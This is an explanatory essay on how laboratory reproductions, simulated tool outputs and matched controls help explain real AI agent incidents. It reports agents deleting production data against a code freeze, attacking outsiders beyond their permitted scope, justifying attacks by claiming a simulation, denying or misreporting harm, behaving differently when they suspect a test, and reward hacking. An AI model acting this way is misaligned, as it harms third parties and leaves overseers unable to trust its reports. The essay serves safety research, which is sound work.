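# What simulated reproductions can and cannot explain about real AI incidents

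## What is a laboratory reproduction of an AI incident, and what might it show?

A laboratory reproduction of an AI incident is an experiment in which researchers recreate some of the conditions of a real incident to see whether a model behaves the same way. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what the people in charge had authorised. The practice is new because the incidents are recent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That same month, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, stopped a set of cyber evaluations after an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project.

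Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define an incident more narrowly in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, counting only events that directly or indirectly cause harm. The wider definition is useful for evaluations, where an agent can leave its permitted scope and someone can stop it before it causes harm.

People who want to know why an agent did harm usually have incomplete records to work with. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually leave out the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 incidents from public reports and found that the reports rarely include the model's version, its instructions, or what the agent had read just before the harmful step. Complete logs would help, but they record only what happened, not what the agent would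 have done if one circumstance had been different. Researchers can try to find that out with an experiment.

### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The program first sends the model a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's task, and a description of the available tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a browser. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the call and gets back the tool output, such as a list of files, an error message or a web page. It adds this output to the history and sends the history to the model, which chooses the next call. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished or the program hits a limit on turns, time or money.

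The model in this loop interacts with the world only through text. This makes reproductions possible, because an experimenter can replace the real service with a program or another language model that writes simulated tool outputs in the same format.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the window fills up, the program replaces the earlier history with a compaction summary, and the agent no longer has the original. Laboratory runs are often too short for this to happen. Wang and colleagues allow between 10 and 26 turns, depending on the simulation. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined runs after incidents in its own cyber evaluations, and one lasted nearly 1,900 actions and went through two compactions.

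### Why the same prompt leads to different actions

A model given the same history twice may act differently the second time, usually because of sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

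Even at temperature zero, a hosted model does not reliably give the same output for the same input. In their talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul (2026) attribute the remaining variation to rounding and server traffic. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them changes the last digits of the sum. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch affects that order. If two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits can change which one the model picks. Some models also route each token to one of several specialised subnetworks with limited capacity. If a subnetwork is full, the token goes elsewhere, so its route also depends on other customers' requests. The speakers rely on forum threads for how often this happens, so I would trust their account of the mechanism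 more than any rate.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises researchers to record the random seed, but warns that both remote services and local programs may still produce different results when rerun with the same seed.

Small differences between two runs of an agent grow. One changed word in a command brings back a different tool output, and the runs then have different histories. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists the changing state of outside services and noise in the execution environment, as well as sampling, among the sources of these differences.

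In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model that was attacking real systems recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Researchers then restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns. It might have stopped later in the other reruns, but its restraint in the original transcript may well have been luck.

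A single rerun therefore proves little, whether or not the harm occurs. Researchers run the experiment many times and report a harm rate, the share of completed runs in which the harm occurs. Even then, they can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something in one run out of twenty on average, there is about a one in five chance that it won't happen in any of thirty reruns.

### Five kinds of reproduction

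Researchers use "reproduction", "replication" and "replay" for quite different experiments. The table orders these experiments from closest to loosest. The target model is the one whose behaviour the experiment measures, and the hazard is the part of the environment blamed for the harm in an incident report.

| Kind | What researchers keep | What they invent | Does a model decide again? |
|---|---|---|---|
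| Replay of recorded outputs | The model's responses and the tool outputs, in order | Nothing, or one repaired component | No, the recorded commands simply run again |
| Restart of the incident's transcript | The history up to a chosen point, and usually the model | A changed fact, and the tool outputs that follow | Yes, from the restart onwards |
| Rebuild from a report | The task, the hazard and whatever else the report states | The missing files, instructions and conversation | Yes, from the beginning |
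| Scenario inspired by the incident | A theme or part of the structure | The rest of the situation | Yes, from the beginning |
| Many generated scenarios | The theme | A different situation for each scenario | Yes, in every scenario |

Replay depends on good records. Mudasiru's tool, agrepl, sits between the agent and the network, records every exchange between them, and later replays the responses with the network shut off. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, records the inputs and outputs of each step in the agent's program. In their example, an agent was asked to sell $1,000 worth of stock but sold 1,000 shares at $190 each. The engineers added a check to the ordering tool, replayed the model's recorded mistake without calling the model again, and confirmed that the check blocked the order.

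This replay is a sound test of the check, but it doesn't show how often the model would confuse dollars with shares, because the model isn't run. Wang and colleagues likewise say that rerunning recorded commands tests only the commands. Strictly speaking, such a replay is a debugging aid rather than a reproduction, since there is no target model to observe.

For exact replay, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also requires the same code and settings, predictable behaviour in the program around the model, and a record of every model response, tool output, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replaying program must check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded answer. The system in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric* (2026) replayed model responses without a live model call in all ten test scenarios, but only two of ten tool-using workloads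 ran to completion because it could not yet substitute recorded tool outputs.

Even a perfect replay does not recreate the outside world. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes replay fidelity as consistency with the record. For a reproduction, fidelity is broader and means how closely the experiment's conditions match those recorded for the incident.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes this reconstruction of a past run from another practice that engineers also call replay, in which a live model receives the recorded inputs and generates new responses. Because the model decides again, it soon makes tool calls that the recording doesn't cover. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), for example, looks up a recorded tool output by the tool's name and the exact arguments of the call, so it has no stored output for a call with new arguments. *Replayable Financial Agents* asks experimenters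 to decide in advance how to handle calls that are missing from the record.

One way to reproduce an incident is to restart its transcript partway through and simulate whatever comes after. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the UK AISI incident, in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked the maintainer of a software project, a real person with no part in the exercise. The researchers produced a compaction summary of the run just before a key event, added facts to it, such as a statement that the maintainer was a real human, and let the model continue with simulated tool outputs. Such an experiment preserves much of the incident, including the agent's earlier mistakes. Anthropic, which edits transcripts in a similar way, warns that a model may misbehave after the restart partly because it is continuing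 what it was already doing.

Outsiders rarely have the transcript of an incident, so Wang and colleagues start from the public report. They build an offline environment that contains the hazard and fill gaps in the report with neutral details. They also build a matched control, which is identical except that it lacks the hazard, and run current models in both. The model they test is usually not the one in the incident, often because nobody outside the company knows which model that was.

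An incident-inspired environment is based on a theme or structure from an incident but is not meant to match the recorded conditions. Anthropic built one around parts of the Hugging Face attack to see how its own models would act in a comparable position. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated pipeline to generate 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a compaction message about failed attempts, a feature that had played a part in the real incident, and the researchers measured whether models then attacked outsiders. They wanted to know whether the behaviour in the incident was isolated or part of something broader. A hundred different situations suit that question better than one faithful copy, though they reveal less about the original run.

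### Four claims, and an example

Researchers may use a reproduction to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A model can do this.
2. A factor raises the harm rate in the laboratory.
3. The factor would raise the harm rate under the incident's conditions.
4. The factor caused this incident.

A claim about harm rates is a general causal claim that a factor makes a kind of failure more likely. "The factor caused this incident" is a single-event causal claim.

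In an invented case, an office agent has to free disk space on an employee's laptop. It deletes a folder named "temp" that the whole department shares, and forty people lose their files. The company's investigator blames the misleading name. A laboratory rebuilds the laptop with made-up files and runs a current model on it 30 times, and the model deletes the shared folder in 12 runs. In a matched control, where the only change is that the folder is named "department-reports", the model deletes it in 1 run of 30. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this wide in this direction would turn up in about one in 2,000 such experiments.

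The researchers have good evidence that a model can make this kind of harmful deletion, and that the folder's name makes it more likely in their setup. But suppose the real employee had been talking to the agent for two hours and had just written that she needed fifty gigabytes of space before noon. The researchers left out the deadline because they didn't know about it. Under that pressure, the agent might delete any large folder, and the name would make no difference.

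Suppose that a second experiment includes the deadline and the original model, and the misleading name still raises the harm rate from 20% to 60%. That would be good evidence that the name matters under the incident's conditions. It wouldn't establish what caused this deletion, because the agent deletes the folder 20% of the time even when the name is honest. The company then recovers the log and finds that the agent ran a script that removed the five largest folders, without having read any folder names beforehand. The investigator was therefore wrong to attribute this deletion to the name, although the results of both experiments were correct.

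Published work can easily shift between claims about what happens in general and claims about a single incident. Wang and colleagues turn each report into a general claim before they test it: that an agent causes the harm more often with the hazard than without it. This makes the report testable, but the claim is no longer about the incident itself, whereas a journalist who explains the Replit deletion is writing about one agent on one occasion. They interpret a positive result more modestly, as showing that the incident can happen today even if the original agent ran another model. Arguing from general evidence to a single event is a separate problem with its own formal treatment.

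Some factors are also much easier to vary than others. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. Researchers can rename a folder in seconds, but they can seldom retrain the model. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about the role of training is indirect because they lacked information about the training.

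### When the model suspects a simulation or a test

A model may write that its situation looks artificial, which matters when judging whether a laboratory result applies to the real incident. Simulation awareness is a model's stated suspicion or belief that its surroundings or tool outputs are not real. Evaluation awareness is its stated suspicion or belief that someone is testing it, particularly for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Both terms cover only what a model writes, in its chain of thought or in answer to a question.

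Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's belief that its environment is simulated from its belief that its behaviour is being tested, because the two can distort a measured harm rate in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in the real world, making the measured rate too high, while one that thinks someone is checking its conduct may hold back, making the rate too low. A model can hold one belief without the other. For example, in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking challenge in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of information, a model can correctly observe that the servers are simulated without wondering whether the exercise is a test of its behaviour. The researchers also distinguish a model that merely raises the possibility of a simulation from one that proceeds on that assumption.

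A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. In the incidents that UK AISI and Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 described real people and services as simulated while attacking them. A reproduction in which the model expresses the same belief may therefore resemble the incident in that respect, although in the laboratory the belief is true.

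## How do simulated tool outputs change what a model does?

Tool outputs strongly influence what an agent does next. In many reproductions, another language model writes them. It has to answer whatever command the target model sends, keep its answers consistent over many turns, and avoid revealing that no command has run. A mistake can change the harm rate, either because the agent acts on the false output or because it starts to suspect a simulation.

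### How Petri imitates a tool

Petri is an open-source program that Anthropic launched in October 2025 for testing models in invented situations. UK AISI used an internal version to study its own incident. Besides the target model, Petri has an auditor, which simulates the user and the tools, and a judge, which scores the target's behavior from the finished transcript.

Each run begins with a seed, a written description of the scenario. According to Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools*, part of the program's documentation, the auditor can set the target's system prompt, register made-up tools, send the user's messages and roll the conversation back to an earlier point. When the target calls a made-up tool, the auditor writes the result without anything being executed, and the target carries on as if the tool had returned it. Petri has a filter that scores the auditor's output for realism, but it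 is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Suppose the target lists the files in a folder, and the auditor invents five names. When the target opens one, the auditor has to invent contents that fit the name and everything else the target has seen. The target might then ask for the file's checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. The auditor, a language model, can write something that looks like a checksum, but it will almost certainly be wrong, and the target may be able to tell.

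In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, into simulated hacking challenges, usually with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the auditor. In early tests, the auditor made errors, including incorrect checksums. The researchers gave it simple tools for calculating such values and warned it about its earlier mistakes. They also told it to watch for signs that Astra had spotted an error and to replace the faulty output when that happened.

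These rollbacks make the transcript more convincing, but real services don't retract their outputs. Researchers who check only the final transcript for simulation awareness miss the exchanges that the auditor erased after the target detected a mistake.

The auditor also decides how hard each step is. To attack an outside software project in these challenges, a model first needed an account on a code-hosting site. Many of Astra's runs ended there because it couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their attack rates as lower bounds. With an easier CAPTCHA, the same model would probably have attacked more often.

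Simulated replies from users can also affect what a model does. Whenever a model asked the user a question, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early tests, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automatic message as permission. A human supervisor might well have refused. But UK AISI's real evaluations use the same kind of automatic message, so the simulation is faithful to them in this respect.

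### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Petri's auditor usually works from a description, whereas OpenAI has records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses them. Researchers take conversations with a model that is already in use, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. They use the frequency of misbehaviour in these responses as their forecast for the new model, and check it against real traffic after release.

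This is harder with a coding agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single run. The researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could do the very damage they are trying to forecast. They therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

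- **The original run.** If the new model repeats a recorded call, the simulator can return the recorded output. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was down at the time.
- **The codebase as it then stood.** The simulator can run commands on a copy, provided they don't depend on the network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These come from other conversations and show what a tool's output normally looks like.
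- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four.

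Most of the evidence on whether the forecasts came true comes from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

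The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of these errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed. Unintended differences in the environment distorted some rates far more than changes in what users were asking did.

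In a similar check on Codex, GPT-5.4 with simulated tools misbehaved at about the same rates as in real internal use. This is encouraging for tool simulation, but the forecasting results from ChatGPT don't show how well the method predicts a new model's behaviour in Codex.

### What a discriminator test leaves open

A discriminator's score is an average over mostly ordinary work, so rare failures barely change it. Suppose the agent starts to do something harmful in one continuation out of 1,000, and the simulator does so badly in those cases that the discriminator always identifies the simulated output. The score would fall from 49.5% to about 49.45%. The simulator also has less information in these cases, because the original run is less useful when the new model takes a different path, as often happens in an incident.

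A score near 50% can also hide flaws in the simulation whose effects cancel out. If the discriminator correctly identifies a clumsy fake in 30% of pairs, picks an unrealistically tidy fake over the real continuation in another 30%, and chooses at random in the rest, it will pick the simulated continuation half the time.

The result also depends on which model acts as the discriminator. Here, GPT-5.4 was both discriminator and simulator, so it may have overlooked flaws that a different or stronger model would notice. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so differences between them could come from the models as well as the tools.

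Even a large gain in realism may leave behaviour unchanged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases in tests for reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored. The simulated transcript passed as real in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This behaviour may not depend much on realism, or the models may still have been responding to the remaining signs of a simulation, since 32.8% is well short of the 50% expected if simulated and real transcripts were indistinguishable.

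Researchers can learn more about a reproduction by comparing how the model behaves than by comparing how the simulation looks. They can run the same model with real and simulated tools and check whether the harm rates match, as Williams and colleagues did with Codex. When the real tools are too dangerous to use, they can at least make this comparison on the harmless parts of the task.

### Faults that look like normal results

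A simulator can look realistic and still be wrong. For *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that imitated a small Hong Kong asset management firm. An agent had to email clients who had agreed to receive marketing, while a manager pressed it to reach more people. The agent's tools were ordinary programs working on 415 invented contact records. During pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults in the sandbox, none of which produced an error message.

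| What the sandbox did | What this could do to the result |
|---|---|
| Returned an empty list when it didn't recognise the syntax of a search | The agent may conclude that nobody matches and search more widely |
| Ignored misspelled field names and returned the whole database | The agent may email ineligible people while believing that it has filtered them out |
| Returned the same plausible figures for every portfolio | The agent can't detect its own errors |
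| Returned the 50 most compliant records when the agent widened a search | The agent can't reach ineligible people, whatever it tries |

Voroshilov reports the effects in the last two rows, while those in the first two are inferences. The faults can bias the result in either direction. The second could make a careful agent look reckless, and the fourth made every agent look safe. Voroshilov found the fourth by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test.

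The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. The analysis also had errors. One summary table showed zeros because it left out a type of breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs. Voroshilov now runs a script of 15 checks before each experiment. Most published reproductions don't say whether anyone tested the simulator in this way, and readers can't tell from the transcripts alone.

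A mock shell, which imitates a command line without a real file system behind it, can also hide accidents. On a real computer, the effect of a command depends on the folder the agent is in and on any links that point elsewhere. Suppose an agent there tries to enter a folder called "old-backup", which doesn't exist, overlooks the error, and deletes everything in the current folder, which holds the live project. In a mock shell that accepts every folder name, the same commands would appear to empty "old-backup", and the researchers would count the run as safe.

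A language model simulating a shell may make the same mistake, because it writes whatever output seems to fit the command. Researchers can avoid this by actually running file commands on a disposable copy, as OpenAI's simulator does where it can. They then need to simulate only the services they can't copy.

### How often models say that their tools are fake

Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in the target's chain of thought, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for eight models in their 100 simulated challenges. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models each did so in less than 10%.

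These figures cover only statements that the tool outputs were invented. Models more often suspected that a service was simulated, but that suspicion is less informative because a real hacking exercise may well include a copy of a public website. Most of the models considered this possibility in most of their runs. All except Astra wrote more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The researchers caution that it isn't always clear from a transcript whether a model means the service or the tool.

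The rates were lower when the researchers restarted the transcript of the real incident. In those runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool outputs were simulated only 9% of the time, perhaps because much of its context came from a real run. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the restarts because it was too often aware of the simulation.

All of these figures depend on how well a grader recognises the statements. Souly and colleagues found that their automated graders sometimes missed Astra's remarks when given a whole transcript, because Astra's reasoning differs from that of earlier models. Grading each message separately gave better results.

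Models can also be suspicious for bad reasons. Astra correctly identified a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA. But it also declared a checksum synthetic, claiming that it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64.

Evaluation awareness should be counted separately. During the task, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of runs. The question may have prompted that answer, or the model may have noticed signs of a test without writing about them. Newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness than Mythos 5, both during the task and when asked.

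### Why the harm rate may be too high or too low

In some runs, Astra gave the simulation as its reason for attacking targets outside the permitted scope, so its measured harm rate may be too high. Astra also attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and seems to have mentioned the simulation more often. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may explain part of the difference between the models, but they can't say how much.

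By contrast, models seem to behave better when they suspect an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they might be in such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests. Likewise, when a reproduction produces no harm, the model may be safe, or it may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

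Dropping the runs in which the model voices a suspicion doesn't solve this. Only about 33 of Astra's 300 completed runs in the 100 challenges would remain, and they would be unrepresentative. A model that gives up early has less time to notice mistakes in the simulation, and one that is planning an attack has more reason to ask whether its target is real. A difference in harm rates between suspicious and unsuspicious runs might therefore not be caused by the suspicion.

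Changing only the instructions gives a clearer result. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks, Souly and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, although the tool outputs were as artificial as before. So even if Astra believed its world was fake, that belief alone didn't determine what it did. However, the added sentence may also have made the exercise look more like an alignment test, which could account for some of the drop.

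### Whether misbehaviour in a suspected simulation counts as evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. In the real incidents, models described real people and services as simulated, sometimes on very weak grounds. The researchers also cite an OpenAI report that found simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though the work was real. A model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes misbehave in real situations that it mistakes for simulations.

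Souly and colleagues add that an attack outside the permitted scope violates the instructions whether or not the target exists. They also note that the model's talk of a simulation may be an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Astra sometimes called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it attacked targets it had earlier called probably real.

A rough calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose one run in 1,000 is simulated, and a model describes 89% of simulated runs and 0.76% of real ones as simulations. In 1,000 runs, it would make about 0.9 correct claims and 7.6 false ones, so nearly nine in ten of its claims to be in a simulation would be wrong. The two percentages come from different tasks and may not count the same kind of statement. Still, the result suggests that it is dangerous for a model to treat a suspicion that it is in a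 simulation as permission to do things it otherwise wouldn't.

A laboratory harm rate can't serve as a forecast. If a model did harm in 30% of the runs in which it believed the world was fake, and never otherwise, the same numbers would give a harm rate of about 27% in the laboratory but 0.23% in real use, or one run in 440. That is more than a hundred times lower than the laboratory rate, though it could still be serious for a company with millions of runs.

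Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also work at UK AISI, raise a more general objection in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Their article predates the incidents of 2026 and concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They accept that an elaborate scenario can show that a model is capable of harmful behaviour. But they say it reveals little about the model's propensity to choose that behaviour without instruction, because nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a less contrived situation.

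They compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. An auditor model could similarly prompt the behaviour being tested, since it works from the scenario description when it writes each tool output. Souly and colleagues checked for this with automated graders and a manual reading of the transcripts, and found no sign that the prompts had encouraged the attacks. But the pipeline that wrote the scenarios had been told what kinds of situation were likely to produce attacks.

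The critics are right that a harm rate from scenarios designed to bring out a behaviour doesn't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Two comparisons of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how much the choice of situations matters. In OpenAI's simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but in UK AISI's hacking challenges, Astra behaved worse. Neither result shows which model is more inclined to do harm in general.

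The critics are also right to ask for simpler explanations. Astra may have correctly recognised a simulation and treated its targets as part of a game. Its 89% rate of saying that tool results were fabricated makes this hard to rule out. This explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well, because Mythos 5 rarely said that its tool results were fabricated and had already attacked a real person.

The real attack also answers part of the objection that the scenarios are contrived. UK AISI had set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that it hadn't designed to provoke an attack on an outsider. The attack shows that the model could do this outside a simulation, and UK AISI is right not to dismiss similar behaviour in the laboratory just because the model called its surroundings fake.

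Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing what a harmful-looking result means by keeping the scenario's structure but replacing the alarming story with a harmless one. In a hacking exercise, the forbidden step could be opening an irrelevant file outside the permitted folder. If models took that step as often as they attacked outsiders, carelessness about scope would be the more likely explanation. If they took it much less often, carelessness alone wouldn't explain the attacks.

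## How can a reproduction test the cause that a report names?

In incident reports, the cause given is usually some part of the agent's surroundings, such as a live database that the agent can access. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University test such explanations with ROGUE-AI, a method that pairs each rebuild of an incident with a matched control. Language-model agents find the reports, build the experiments and review them, and ordinary code determines whether harm occurred.

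### The report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues divide each report into five parts. The right-hand column below lists the parts for their reproduction of the Replit deletion. The production database holds the application's live data, the test suite is a set of programs that check whether the application works, and a code freeze is a temporary ban on changes.

| Part | Meaning | In the Replit rebuild |
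|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user asks for | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | The files, tools and rules around the agent | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | The part of the environment that the report blames | A test suite that uses the production database |
| Action | The agent's harmful step | Running the tests |
| Harm | The damage | Loss of production records |

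For a given model, the effect of the hazard is:

effect = P(harm | do(hazard present)) − P(harm | do(hazard absent))

P stands for probability, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of finding it already in place. This matters because companies that let an agent work on live data may also be careless in other ways, and a survey of real deployments couldn't easily separate the effect of live data from the effect of carelessness.

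Wang and colleagues estimate a hazard's effect by subtracting the harm rate without the hazard from the harm rate with it. If a model causes harm in 6 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, the estimate is 40 percentage points. The formula applies to one model at a time, so a report's explanation can hold for one model and fail for another.

After each session, a program inspects the files, database rows, payments or sent mail to determine whether the harm occurred. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account because an agent may omit or deny the harm. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

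### Five conditions for a valid test

Wang and colleagues require each rebuild to meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm when the hazard is present | A scripted reckless agent, and a model with instructions to be reckless, try to cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the matched control | The same reckless runs must end without harm there |
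| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally meets the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes | A model from a different vendor than the builder's walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A "claim card" ties each element to a sentence in the report, and a build with an added rule, pressure or hint fails |

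The estimate is valid inside the laboratory when agents can reach the hazard, the hazard is needed, and the control differs as little as possible. If no agent could reach the hazard, a harm rate of zero would mean nothing. If the control also had a different prompt, the prompt might explain the result.

The natural path and fidelity to the report connect the experiment to the incident. Without them, researchers could correctly measure the effect of the hazard they created but fail to test the report's claim.

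### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) quotes the directive Lemkin had given the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

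SaaStr lists five problems in its own account, including a code freeze that the platform couldn't enforce, and says the shared database was the biggest problem. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit now gives a published application its own production database, separate from the development database.

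Other accounts emphasize different factors. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry describes the repeated instructions that the agent ignored and doesn't mention the shared database. When reports offer several explanations, researchers have to choose one to test, and Wang and colleagues chose the database. Their agent works under a code freeze in both versions, so the comparison doesn't test what the freeze contributed.

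### The rebuild

In the rebuild, the agent works in a container with no connection to the outside world. The system prompt declares a code freeze, and the user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to a file in the repository, preview, testing and production share a database. The test suite begins by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair deletes 1,206 production records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

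The rebuilt action differs from the one in the published accounts. Heise online quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran a command that pushes changes to the database. The quoted text doesn't mention running tests. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) does quote Lemkin's complaint that "you can't even run a unit test without risking a database wipe." That makes the rebuilt action plausible, but doesn't show that the agent took it. The agent's account may also be wrong, as its account of the backups was.

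SaaStr describes nine days of work and eleven warnings in capital letters, but The Stack points out that Lemkin also never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct a mechanism when a report gives none, and that a reconstruction that departs from the report can misrepresent the harm.

Across the models the researchers tested, the production records disappeared in about half of the incident sessions (those with the hazard) and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 6 sessions or in a further 60, though its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. In separately reported three-session comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records once. Most of the deletions therefore probably came from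 the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The program around the model may also matter. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Both asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted the records in three sessions.

### What the matched control adds

The zero in the Replit controls was almost guaranteed. An agent can run the tests in both versions, but in the controls the tests use a temporary database, so they have no production records to destroy. The comparison confirms that the shared database makes an ordinary action destructive, but it doesn't show that the shared database made the agent more likely to run the tests.

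A hazard can also work by changing the agent's decision. When an attacker has planted an instruction in a web page, the matched control replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length. If the agent sends private data to the attacker only when the instruction is there, the instruction has changed what the agent does. The misleading folder name in the invented office laptop example works the same way.

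The effect formula gives the same kind of number in both cases, but the remedies differ. A company can remove the first danger by separating its databases, without changing the agent's behaviour. The second danger, planted instructions, requires an agent that ignores them or a safeguard that stops the agent from acting on them.

### Results across 108 rebuilds

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents and kept the 199 that they could verify, that resulted from an action the agent chose, and that they could rebuild without training a model. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and root cause, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents, with at least one from every class. They ran each of five models three times in each condition.

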